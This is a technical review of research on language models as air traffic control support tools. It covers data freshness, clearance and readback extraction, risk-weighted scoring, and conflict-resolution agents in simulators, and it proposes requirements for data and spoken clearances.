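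The team scored 18 models by averaging their success rates on cases where people wanted a new lookup and cases where they didn't, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 per cent. Most models made more lookups with timestamps, both when people wanted one and when they didn't. They also made more lookups in longer conversations, which suggests to the researchers that the models were using the number of messages as a rough measure of time. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

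A general reminder in the prompt that time was passing had little or no effect. Worked examples helped a few of the stronger models, and further training produced large gains in open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tests used everyday tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents in a control room. But newer agents still have trouble with time. *Words to World* (2026) tests agents on tasks in physical environments. Claude Code with the Opus 5 model met every timing criterion on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex on 8.

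It is therefore safer for ordinary software to decide when data is too old. One tool call could return all the relevant traffic with every position projected to the same time, so the data would be as consistent as a snapshot and as current as a query result. The software should then repeat the conflict check on new data just before the advice appears. Mallard, the planning program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), does something similar inside its own simulation. It resolves the earliest conflict, then simulates the airspace again before resolving the next, because the first change may have removed later conflicts or created new ones.

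### Nine models without a traffic display

Ghazanfari and colleagues tested models as controllers without any live state. Their transcript of the San Francisco Bay flight has 36 turns, each with a pilot's call and the real controller's reply. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a few lines assigning the role to pages of rules and ready-made replies. They ran each prompt with and without a transcript of the second flight as an example. The input included the model's own earlier replies in half of the conversations and the real controller's in the other half. The nine models generated 19,440 replies in all.

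Another model, GPT-5.5, rated 4,500 of these replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for the use of call signs and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, reached 2.86 for correctness. The replies sounded like a controller's but often gave the wrong instruction. A listener who takes fluent phraseology as a sign of competence would be less likely to check the instruction.

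Many of the correct replies depended on facts that no model had. When the pilot asked to practise at Hayward, the controller advised against it because there were flocks of birds on both runways. Other replies gave the position of nearby aircraft or the current air pressure. The two most detailed prompts told the model to assume that conditions were clear unless the pilot reported a problem. The example flight could supply typical wording, but not the situation on the day. Although it made eight models' replies more similar to the real controller's, it did not reliably improve the ratings from GPT-5.5.

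The longest, most detailed prompt did worst when the conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies. The researchers measured how much of the real controller's wording each reply reproduced in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the example flight included, the shortest prompt scored 0.244 and the longest 0.159. Under the longest prompt, similarity fell during the first ten turns and did not recover. Using the real controller's replies in the history instead raised the longest prompt's score to 0.224.

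The researchers attribute this to a build-up of errors, in which a bare "Roger" in the input makes another "Roger" more likely. The model that left out the handover to Hayward had already answered "Roger" several times in a row.

But the prompt was part of the cause. It listed "Roger" as the required reply to more than a dozen kinds of call, including the one before the Hayward handover, so the model was following its instructions. The history mattered too, since reading the real controller's replies was enough to correct the model's answer. Under the three lightest prompts, though, it made little difference whose replies the model read. The experiment shows that bad instructions and a bad history can reinforce each other, but it doesn't show that every long dialogue goes wrong.

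Agents can also misinterpret references to time in long dialogues. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how models answer questions about time, reports that agents lose track of expressions such as "since our previous discussion", and recommends a separate memory that stores events by time. For an air traffic assistant, the record of issued clearances is the obvious source for this memory. If the agent recommended heading 350 for B and the controller chose a climb instead, the old recommendation would still be in the dialogue, and an agent that mistook it for an issued clearance would predict the wrong path.

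The real history also introduced a new error. The controller's replies contained winds, altimeter settings and codes for the current airport information, and models that read them began to add such details to their own replies. The controller's values were correct when given, but the models had no feed of current values and made up their own. The average score for avoiding invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4. An altimeter setting is the air pressure that the pilot enters so that the altimeter shows the correct height, and an error of a tenth of an inch of mercury shifts the reading by about 100 ft.

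GPT-5.5 rated only the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's in each combination of model, prompt, example and history, so these averages are probably too high. However, a human expert who rated 180 of the same replies gave higher scores, averaging 3.79 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. The expert worked alone, could see GPT-5.5's scores, and once gave full marks to a reply that mentioned traffic approaching a runway when nobody had reported any. Both raters still scored the replies much lower for correctness than for use of call signs.

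No pilot could question a wrong instruction, and all the results come from a single flight. The task was dialogue, and no model had a traffic display or had to keep two aircraft 5 NM apart. The low scores therefore don't show how well the same models would do with accurate positions and a conflict check. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that longer prompts would bring little further improvement and that researchers should connect models to live operational data. Until then, they would keep the models out of the control loop.

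### A requirement for the data

Before a support tool shows any advice, its software should confirm that every aircraft position used in the advice comes from a surveillance report no more than 8 seconds old. It should also project all positions to one common time. The data must include every aircraft that could come within the separation minimum during the look-ahead time. Each clearance, weather report and airspace notice must include its time, unit and source, and the software must mark any position that is coasted or comes from satellite navigation alone. If a check fails, the tool must not present the advice as normal.

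An evaluator can replay recorded traffic and introduce one fault at a time: delay B's position by 15 seconds, delete its track but leave its flight plan, move its broadcast position 1.1 NM south while the radar position stays correct, or remove the units. The tool passes if it reports the fault or gives the same advice it gives with correct data. It should also detect a climb that the controller never entered, which is possible only once the aircraft leaves its level.

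The 8-second figure comes from EUROCONTROL's surveillance specification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency refers to edition 1.2 of that specification in its rules for ground equipment, according to *Standardisation Activity*, a list kept by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment. A draft of edition 2.0 was open for comment until 26 August 2026, according to EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* (2026). The specification sets how often surveillance equipment must deliver positions and does not cover the text that a language model reads. Using its interval as an age limit for that text is an inference, as are the requirements on completeness and source. The results of Cheng and colleagues support having ordinary software check the text's age, though those results come from outside air traffic control.

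## Understanding clearances and readbacks

A support tool that monitors the radio frequency could pick up clearances that the controller hasn't typed in yet. Before it can check them for conflicts, the tool must turn the audio or transcript into data that specify which aircraft will change what, to which value, and from when.

Engineers usually do this in two steps. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words, and a second program, which can be a language model, sorts the words into fields. If the controller clears aircraft B from the crossing example to "climb flight level 360 after passing RIVER", the program should record B's callsign, the action (climb), the value (flight level 360) and the condition (after RIVER, a named point on the route).

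Checking a readback also requires converting speech into structured fields. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, 2022) reports the European HAAWAII project's results for Iceland's en-route controllers. The project first compared the controller's words with the pilot's. This worked very badly, because pilots shorten or omit callsigns and drop units, and "nineteen eight" can mean the same frequency as "one one nine decimal eight". The project then converted both transmissions into a common set of concepts and compared those.

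One wrong field can make the rest of the record useless. Suppose RIVER is 40 NM ahead of B, so that B will reach it after five minutes and only then start to climb. If the program records the callsign, action and level correctly but omits the condition, the tool predicts that B will climb now and reports that the conflict with A is solved. In fact, B will still be within about 100 ft of flight level 350 when the two aircraft lose separation, 5.1 minutes into the encounter.

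### A thousand transmissions at Changi

Two studies led by Yujing Chang at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore measured how often language models get these fields right. The first, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, published in May 2026), used 1,000 real transmissions from Changi Airport's ground-control frequencies. Eleven models had to name the action and extract the fields from clean transcripts, with no worked examples in the prompt.

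The scoring reflects the harm an error could do. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated each kind of field, and their ratings gave the callsign a weight of 1, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.3 and a greeting 0.05. A transmission's score is the weighted share of its critical fields that the model got right. If the model gets a high-risk action wrong, such as an instruction to hold position, the score is zero. A stricter version of the score gives credit only if the action and every critical field are correct.

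| Model | Risk-weighted score | Everything critical correct | Seconds per transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 25% | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 26% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 42% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 16% | 3.4 |

The top three models have almost the same weighted score, but GPT-5.1 got all the critical information right far more often than the two Gemini models. Its errors were concentrated in fewer transmissions. This is better for a conflict check, because a record with one wrong field may be no more useful than a record with three.

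The stronger models got more than 94 per cent of callsigns right in many cases. Runways were much harder, and some of the Qwen models recognised fewer than one in five, although the recordings contain only 68 references to runways. These results all concern taxiing aircraft. A controller who separates aircraft in the air uses levels and headings far more, and we can't tell from the Changi recordings how well a model would extract those.

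### From transcripts to speech

Chang and colleagues then replaced the clean transcripts with the output of five speech recognisers. They tested this only with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that was already well behind the leaders. The model's risk-weighted score fell from 0.45 to between 0.04 and 0.07 with four versions of Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI, and to 0.01 with the fifth recogniser, wav2vec2. The share of transmissions in which it got every critical item right fell from 16 per cent to zero with all five.

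With Whisper, the model recognised the type of action about as well as before, but it lost the callsigns, runways and taxiways. A listener can't guess their letters and numbers from the rest of the sentence.

The fall may overstate how much meaning the recognisers lost. A field counted as correct only if its words overlapped almost completely with the reference, so "27" could be marked wrong where the reference had "two seven" unless the software first converted both to the same form. Mekerishvili (2025), in *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models*, found a much smaller loss. She gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, 500 transmissions from a Dutch air traffic simulator and scored the results by hand. The model reached an F1 of 0.95 on human transcripts and 0.86 on the output of a Whisper model fine-tuned for the task. F1 combines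 the share of reported fields that are right with the share of actual fields that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

Simulator speech is usually cleaner than live radio, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. Together they suggest that a general-purpose recogniser is unsuitable and that training on controllers' speech recovers much of the lost accuracy. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, using recordings from 12 American airports, cut the word error rate from 80 per cent to under 15, according to Halldale's *AI system developed to decode aviation radio*. That is still high for clearances. If each word had an independent 15 per cent chance of error, a ten-word clearance would be transcribed correctly about one time in five.

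### A score that doesn't average errors away

The second Nanyang study, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, August 2026), scores a model's output with a geometric mean instead of a weighted average, so that an output that loses the callsign gets a low score even if everything else is right.

Let mᵢ be 1 if field i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let wᵢ be its weight. The linear average for one action is Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ. The geometric score is

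exp( Σwᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σwᵢ )

where ε is 0.00001, a small number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Take the clearance to climb after passing RIVER, with weights of 1 for the callsign, 1 for the altitude and 0.5 for the condition. If only the altitude is wrong, the linear average is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. In the geometric score, the two correct fields contribute practically nothing to the sum and the altitude contributes ln(0.00001), or −11.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives −4.6, and exp(−4.6) is 0.01.

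| Error | Linear average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| condition lost | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| altitude wrong | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| altitude wrong and condition lost | 0.40 | 0.001 |

A real case from the study has the same pair of scores. The controller cleared "Norshuttle 4502" to climb to flight level 340 and be level by a point called KILNU. Claude Haiku 4.5 attached "Norshuttle" to the name of the point and reported no callsign. The output therefore didn't identify which aircraft was cleared to climb, yet it had an F1 of 0.89. Its linear average was 0.60 and its geometric score was 0.01.

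The test set had 500 transmissions from American and European recordings, which five controllers had labelled by hand. More than a third contained several actions, and just over half contained a condition. Of the eight models given no examples, GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 0.74 and a geometric score of 0.54. It recovered every action and required field in 44 per cent of transmissions.

The gap between 0.74 and 0.54 isn't a direct measure of danger, because the two scales differ and a geometric mean penalizes errors by design. The matching was also strict. GPT-5.4 often put "turn left heading 280" into a single field instead of separating the turn from the number, and this counted as a missed heading. The number was still there in 86 of 93 cases, and ordinary software could have retrieved it. Conditions account for much of the rest. When Chang and colleagues made them optional, GPT-5.4's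 geometric score rose to 0.71.

The weights come from a survey of 40 controllers, 30 of them in China and five each in Singapore and India. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated errors in altitude and runway at 8.8 on average, heading at 7.2, conditions at 5.1 and speed at 2.6. Only eight of the 40 worked in en-route control, and they disagreed widely about conditions. An en-route centre might well choose higher weights for headings and conditions. But the ranking of the models barely changed when every field had the same weight.

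The exact scores are less certain than the ranking. If ε were 0.001, a lost condition would score 0.25 instead of 0.10. The team reports that scores stayed the same when it varied ε over four orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

The better argument for the geometric score is that it agrees more closely with controllers' judgment. Controllers rated how well 200 outputs preserved the operational meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear average and 0.44 with F1. A developer who selects a model by F1 alone would therefore often get outputs that controllers consider worse. Ghazanfari's team saw something similar in its dialogue test, where correct phraseology accompanied wrong instructions.

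### Underrating a bad readback

The same study tested whether models can judge a pilot's readback. Chang and colleagues generated 1,000 readbacks, 100 for each of ten types. In one type, the controller clears a flight to level 310 and the pilot reads back 410. Other types omit a heading, swap two digits of the callsign or leave out a condition. Three types are correct, including readbacks that add an "uh" or express the same number differently. The model had to rate each readback as correct, high risk, critical or extreme.

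The dangerous downgrade rate is the share of readbacks that the model rates below their true level. GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 0.459 and Qwen-plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, 0.049. Their geometric scores for extracting fields were almost identical, at 0.338 and 0.343, so the extraction scores did not reflect the ninefold difference in downgrade rate.

The denominator of the underrating rate includes the 300 correct readbacks, which no model can underrate. Among the 700 faulty ones, GPT-4o-mini underrated 66 per cent and Qwen-plus 7 per cent. The study's second measure, which weights each downgrade by its size, shows that most of GPT-4o-mini's downgrades were by a single level. The model usually rated a critical error as high risk and less often accepted it as correct. Rating a critical error as high risk does no harm if the tool alerts the controller to every error, but it matters if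 the tool sorts alerts by urgency and holds back the lower ones.

A low dangerous downgrade rate can also come from excessive caution. A program that rated every readback as extreme risk would have a rate of zero and be useless. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, with the lowest rate of all the untrained models (0.031) but the correct risk level in only 24 per cent of cases. Qwen-plus chose the correct level in 53 per cent, and most of its errors were overestimates. An evaluator therefore needs to count false alarms as well as dangerous downgrades.

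Adding definitions of the risk levels and worked examples to the prompt was enough to close the ninefold gap. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 0.049, the same rate Qwen-plus had without these additions.

### What training repaired

Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models on separate examples. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a geometric score of 0.11 for extraction. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,035 examples raised it to 0.52. A second version, trained with heavier penalties for mistakes in altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns, scored 0.69, higher than GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning. Its recall of headings was 68 per cent, compared with 21 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

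Some of that second gain may come from extra training rather than the weighting, since the weighted version went through its examples three times and the ordinary one twice. Training also teaches a model where the annotators draw the boundaries between fields, which raises its score without improving its understanding. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because GPT-5.4 had neither the training nor the longer prompt, and the longer prompt alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.49 to 0.71.

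After training, three small models assigned the correct risk level to between 91 and 94 per cent of readbacks, up from between 24 and 38 per cent. The dangerous downgrade rate fell to 0.06 and 0.08 in the two Qwen models. It rose from 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama because the model stopped treating nearly everything as dangerous.

The models still struggled most with conditions. Before training, the three models for which the study gives detailed results scored an F1 of only 0.08 to 0.38 at identifying readbacks that omitted a condition. These cases remained difficult after training, partly because the training set contained few of them. The trained models still tended to treat "after passing RIVER" as an optional detail of the climb, although the aircraft may not climb until it has passed RIVER. Even the best fine-tuned version made at least one error in four out of ten transmissions.

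Chang's team ran all these models in April and May 2026, so the percentages don't cover later releases. The large gains from prompts and training suggest that the figures will change quickly, but critical fields need to be counted separately whichever model is used.

### Watching for errors on the frequency

A readback monitor compares each clearance with the pilot's reply and alerts the controller if they differ. In *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small trained classifier first guesses the type of error. It can also report that an exchange fits no known type, which matters because many radio calls aren't readbacks. Software then retrieves similar past exchanges and adds them to the prompt of a language model, which needs no additional training. The language model lists the intent and critical fields of both transmissions, compares them, explains any mismatch and proposes a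 correction.

On partly synthetic data, the system classified 91 per cent of exchanges correctly and corrected 97 per cent of the faulty readbacks. At 91 per cent accuracy, most alarms could still be false if errors are rare. Suppose one readback in 100 is wrong and the system classifies 91 per cent of both correct and faulty readbacks correctly. In 1,000 readbacks, it would catch about nine of the ten errors and raise 89 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The HAAWAII project aimed to detect more than 50 per cent of errors with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent, but at a 10 per cent rate most alarms would also be false if errors were this rare.

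Deng and colleagues describe another design, which Mustafa Semih Sadak published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2026. It divides the work among four specialised language-model agents and combines their findings with safety rules using Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of an error with each new piece of evidence. Several agents can catch more errors than one agent if they make different mistakes, but their errors will tend to coincide if they all read the same faulty transcript.

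*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could recognize danger from radio traffic at airports without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to each other on a shared frequency. The team used GPT-4o to write transcripts of such traffic at Half Moon Bay in California, had people with flying experience review them, and asked the models whether each situation was normal or dangerous. The test contained 63 dangerous and 31 normal scenarios.

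| Model | Dangerous situations missed | False alarms in normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 0% |

These results use the prompt that worked best for each model on the same test, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance. Also, with only 63 cases, a model that misses none could still have a true miss rate of almost 5 per cent.

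Noise did less damage in Darrell and colleagues' study than at Changi. When they added increasing noise to synthetic recordings of the calls, three small open models got worse only gradually. Because pilots repeat their positions, a model can recognise that two aircraft are on final approach to the same runway even if several words are missing, but it can't recover a flight level that the controller gave only once if noise hides it. The team designed its system for reviewing flights after they land, when a wrong answer wastes some of an analyst's time.

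One failure in this study is directly relevant to turning text into fields. Mistral 7B often identified the danger correctly in its written reasoning, but reported a milder category or normal traffic when it had to convert that reasoning into a structured answer. A person who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

### Seconds per transmission

The controller has to correct a wrong readback at once, so a monitor's alert must come quickly. At Changi, GPT-5.1 averaged 4 seconds per transmission and the Gemini models about 15. The slowest, Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode, averaged 20. Speech recognition added up to 1.1 seconds. In the later study, GPT-5.4 took a median of 2.3 seconds for extraction, and most models judged a readback in 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

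The thousand transmissions at Changi contain about 1.2 hours of speech, an average of 4.3 seconds each. On a continuously busy frequency, a model that takes 15 seconds to process each one would fall further behind with every call. Running several copies in parallel would let the system keep up with the traffic, but each alert would still arrive 15 seconds late. In that time, an aircraft climbing towards the wrong level at 2,000 ft a minute gains 500 ft, half the minimum vertical separation.

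### A requirement for spoken clearances

A support tool must have a complete record of a spoken clearance before relying on it in a conflict check. The record must contain a callsign that matches exactly one aircraft, the action, the value with its unit, and either a condition or an explicit "none". If a field is missing or uncertain, the tool must mark the clearance as unconfirmed and run the check both with and without it. The tool must not predict a conditional change before the aircraft meets the condition. If a readback differs from the clearance in any field, the tool must alert the controller within five seconds of the pilot's last word.

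An evaluator can test the tool on recorded radio traffic from the sector where it will be used, without supplying transcripts, and alter one field of a readback at a time. Some readbacks should have a wrong level, some a similar callsign and some a missing condition. Others should differ only in hesitations or in how a number is spoken, and these must not cause an alert. The evaluator reports missed errors and false alarms separately for each field. The tool fails if it records any wrong callsign, level, heading or condition as confirmed, even if every other field is right.

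ICAO's procedures make the controller responsible for checking readbacks. Extending that duty to software is an inference, as are the five-second limit and the double conflict check. Both studies by Chang's team support scoring critical fields separately. The Changi study supports testing with speech, though its evidence on speech comes from one older model.

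## Proposing a resolution

Accurate positions and complete clearances only show an agent where the aircraft are going. To give advice, the agent has to choose a change of heading, level or speed. It works in a loop: it reads the traffic, finds the conflict or receives it from another program, chooses a manoeuvre, issues the command, and checks whether the conflict has gone.

Three studies have tested language models in this loop, all in the BlueSky simulator and with no controller taking part. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024) gave an agent every step except detection. *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, 2026) tested whether a small language model could choose headings. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Iman Sharifi, Alex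 Zongo and Peng Wei) trained a model to adjust the speed of delivery drones. The studies' success rates are not comparable because the tasks differ.

| Study | Who detects the conflict | Manoeuvres | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriuškevičius and Sun | BlueSky's built-in detector | heading and level changes | no loss of separation |
| Xue and colleagues | a separate straight-line projection | turns of 22.5 or 45 degrees | the aircraft reaches its waypoint without a collision |
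| Sharifi, Zongo and Wei | no separate step; the prompt describes the two nearest drones ahead | speed up, hold, slow down | the drone finishes without a near mid-air collision |

### An agent with five tools

Andriuškevičius and Sun's agent can call five tools. One lists every aircraft with its position, heading, altitude and speed. Another returns the pairs in conflict, with the time and distance of their closest approach. A third monitors the traffic for a chosen number of seconds and reports what changed, and a fourth sends a command to the simulator. The fifth searches a library of past conflicts.

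The detector uses the same straight-line calculation as the crossing example, as Andriuškevičius (2024) explains in a master's thesis of the same title. The detector therefore gives the model the miss distance, and the model's task is to pick a new heading or level that increases it.

In one example, three airliners at flight level 300 converge on the same point from the north, east and south. The detector lists three pairs, all due to lose separation in a little over three minutes. The agent turns the southbound aircraft from heading 180 to 225 and checks again. One pair is still on course to pass 1.5 NM apart, so the agent has one of the two descend 2,000 ft. The detector then reports no conflict. The aircraft flew almost 10 NM between the agent's first and second checks, which took about a minute, so the single heading change used roughly a third of the available time.

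The researchers also divided the work among three agents. A planner writes a plan in plain words, an executor turns it into commands, and a verifier watches the result and makes a new plan if a conflict remains.

They tested both arrangements on 120 generated scenarios, 40 each with two, three and four aircraft. The aircraft met head-on, at right angles, on nearly parallel courses or converging on a point, and in half of the scenarios at least one was climbing or descending. Without intervention, every scenario would have ended in a collision. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both at temperature 0.3.

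| Model and arrangement | Resolved | Loss of separation | Collision (within 300 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, one agent with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, with or without library | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B, three agents, with or without library | 115 | 3 | 2 |

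The best configuration resolved all but one scenario. Dividing the work helped Llama far more than GPT-4o. Llama could take in only 8,000 tokens at a time, and a conflict between four aircraft used nearly all of them.

This is an early result, and the task was made easier by the absence of other traffic. When two aircraft were at the same level, almost any climb or descent of 2,000 ft would have resolved the conflict if made promptly. Andriuškevičius and Sun did not run a conventional solver on the same scenarios. They also scored only safety, so the results give little information on how far the aircraft flew out of their way, as Xue and colleagues point out.

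### What the library added

After each run, a language model turns the log into a short document. The model describes the conflict, sorts the commands into those that removed at least one conflicting pair and those that did not, and gives a reason for each classification. It also replaces absolute values with relative ones, so "climb to 22,000 ft" becomes "climb 2,000 ft". When an agent later describes a new conflict, the software returns the document with the most similar description.

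The library raised the single Llama agent's success rate from 52 to 76 per cent and the single GPT-4o agent's from 93 to 99. It did not change the overall success rate of either three-agent arrangement.

The improvement may not show that the agents learned anything general. Andriuškevičius reports keeping 110 documents "out of a potential 120", which suggests that the documents came from the same 120 scenarios used in the test. If so, an agent could look up notes on the same conflict it was trying to solve. A fair test would use one set of scenarios to build the library and another to test the agents.

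Agents also failed because they sometimes copied an old solution from a document even though the new conflict was different. In one case, this sent two conflicting aircraft to the same altitude.

### Plans that contradict their own numbers

In one of the failed runs the thesis examines, the Llama planner sent one aircraft to 15,500 ft and another to 16,000 ft. It correctly calculated the difference as 500 ft, but then described this as more than the required 2,000 ft. The verifier reported that no conflict remained, although its own tool had just listed one.

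GPT-4o made different mistakes. A single agent told one aircraft to climb to a level where it had already sent another. In a three-agent run, the planner's instructions included stopping a descending aircraft at its current altitude, but the executor skipped that line, apparently because it did not treat "maintain" as a change. With both models, verifiers also issued new plans too soon, because a conflict still existed while an aircraft was on its way to a safe level. These new plans sometimes made things worse.

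Andriuškevičius rewrote the prompts to address these errors and reran the failed scenarios. Across GPT-4o's four arrangements, failures fell from 17 to two. Some of those scenarios might have succeeded by chance on a second attempt, even with the old prompts. The rerun also left out the scenarios that had succeeded the first time, so it did not test whether the new prompts would make any of them fail.

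One of the new instructions gives the planner the rule of thumb that an aircraft needs about 25 seconds to change altitude by 1,000 ft, which is a rate of 2,400 ft a minute. In the three-airliner example the aircraft descended at 1,500 ft a minute, and a heavy airliner in the crossing example might climb at only 500 ft a minute, taking two minutes to climb 1,000 ft. A tool should take climb rates from performance data for the aircraft type, because a verifier with the wrong rate will again check the plan too early.

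GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and current models probably make fewer arithmetic errors. But better arithmetic would not prevent a model from forgetting an earlier instruction or dropping a line when it passes text to another agent.

### A small network did as well

Xue and colleagues gave a language model a narrower task. One aircraft must reach a waypoint while five others cross its path at random speeds and headings. A separate program projects the aircraft's course towards the waypoint and calls the model only if it finds a conflict. The model then chooses between flying straight on and turning 22.5 or 45 degrees to either side.

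The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. With d as the closest distance and d_min as the separation minimum, the reward for a step with a loss of separation is

−1 + 0.4 × d/d_min

A step without a loss of separation earns 0.02, minus small penalties for turning and for pointing away from the waypoint. Without the partial credit from the second term, the model often held its course when no single turn could prevent the loss of separation, because turning was penalized and seemed to bring no benefit. In the crossing example, doing nothing would score −0.66, the mistaken right turn −0.91, and the left turn about 0.02.

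The team compared GPT-2 with a small conventional neural network that received the same training rewards, and ran each for 1,000 episodes.

| Program | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 64.3% | −2.30 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 65.9% | −2.83 |
| Trained GPT-2 | 94.8% | −0.76 |
| Trained network | 96.1% | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.1 per cent for its "deconfliction agent", but that is the conventional network's result. GPT-2 succeeded in 13 fewer episodes, which could be chance, but its lower reward shows that it also made more unnecessary turns.

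The network had about 12,000 trainable parameters, while the retrained part of GPT-2 had more than seven million. GPT-2 learned faster, peaking after about 18,000 episodes compared with roughly 100,000 for the network, but it got worse when trained beyond 20,000 episodes.

The untrained network turns more or less at random and still succeeds almost two times out of three, so a success rate in this task means little unless it is compared with that baseline. The trained GPT-2 failed in 52 of 1,000 episodes.

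An added layer converted GPT-2's internal state directly into one of the five headings, so the model did not write its advice, either. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to steer, but it does not test whether the model can explain a turn or follow a controller's wishes.

Xue and colleagues separately tested a translator that turns sentences such as "Can you speed this simulation up?" into BlueSky commands. Software retrieves the relevant parts of the simulator's manual, one agent picks the command, and another fills in the values. With the model Qwen2.5 7B, this arrangement was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a single agent. Two other small models reached only 44 and 50 per cent with the same division of work. The team has not yet connected the translator to the program that chooses the turns. They intend these agents for simulation,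 training and trying out new designs, not for replacing controllers.

### Drones that learned from a rule book

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei simulated delivery drones flying routes that merge and cross over Frisco, Texas. They first wrote a program of if-then rules. For example, a drone far from the next waypoint slows down if another is close ahead and speeds up if one is close behind. In under ten minutes, the program produced more than 38,000 examples, each pairing a traffic situation with the action the rules prescribed.

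The team then trained Qwen-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, in two ways. One version learned to reproduce the rules' answers. The other generated four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. On new examples, the original model matched the rules 27 per cent of the time, the first version 88 per cent, and the second 53 per cent.

Next, the team put each model in control of ten drones, while the rule program flew the rest. The table gives the average number of near mid-air collisions per run over ten runs. The figures in brackets show the share of the model's drones that finished without a near collision.

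| Scenario | Untrained | Trained on the rules' answers | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 (12%) | 1.0 (77%) | 1.7 (57%) |
| B | 3.4 (20%) | 1.9 (62%) | 3.0 (27%) |
| C | 4.0 (5%) | 1.9 (52%) | 2.3 (42%) |

Training clearly helped, but even with the best version, between a quarter and a half of the drones had at least one near miss. In scenario C, the version trained by reward had the fewest near misses between its own drones, but it had more near misses with drones that followed the rules than the other trained version did. A model that coordinates well with copies of itself may not coordinate as well with traffic that behaves differently.

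*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* compares the trained models only with the untrained one, not with the rule program itself, and leaves rule-based and reinforcement-learning methods to future work. The results therefore don't show whether the rules alone would have produced fewer near misses. If so, the language model is a slower and less accurate copy of a short program. If the rules would have done just as badly, the fault lies in the training examples. The untrained model also took about 0.2 seconds per drone for a short answer, so ten drones would need two seconds at every step.

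### Newer models and denser traffic

In these experiments, GPT-4o or smaller models controlled no more than ten aircraft at a time. Studies with newer models or more aircraft tested other tasks. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, on radio dialogue. Gould and colleagues asked models to create traffic with up to 30 aircraft, and they show two examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one of which met the request. Neither study measured how well a current frontier model would separate aircraft in a full sector.

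The number of pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. Four aircraft form six pairs, and 30 form 435. Any of those pairs could become a new conflict after a turn, so the 99 per cent from the small scenarios may not hold in a busy sector.

### What a language model could add

Conventional software has handled this geometry for decades. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* cites a 1998 paper by Nicolas Durand and Jean-Marc Alliot on optimal resolution of en-route conflicts. *Cluster & Disperse* (2025) surveys methods that treat the separation minimum as a mathematical constraint and search for heading, speed or level changes that satisfy it. More recent work, such as *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), uses reinforcement learning.

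Solvers have weaknesses too. One method in that survey enforces separation only at waypoints, so two aircraft could come too close between waypoints. Many methods assume that an aircraft turns instantly, which can cause large errors in the predicted distance, though another model in the survey accounts for gradual turns, wind and delay. Engineers can correct such faults once they know of them, but it is much harder to find out why a language model put two aircraft on the same level.

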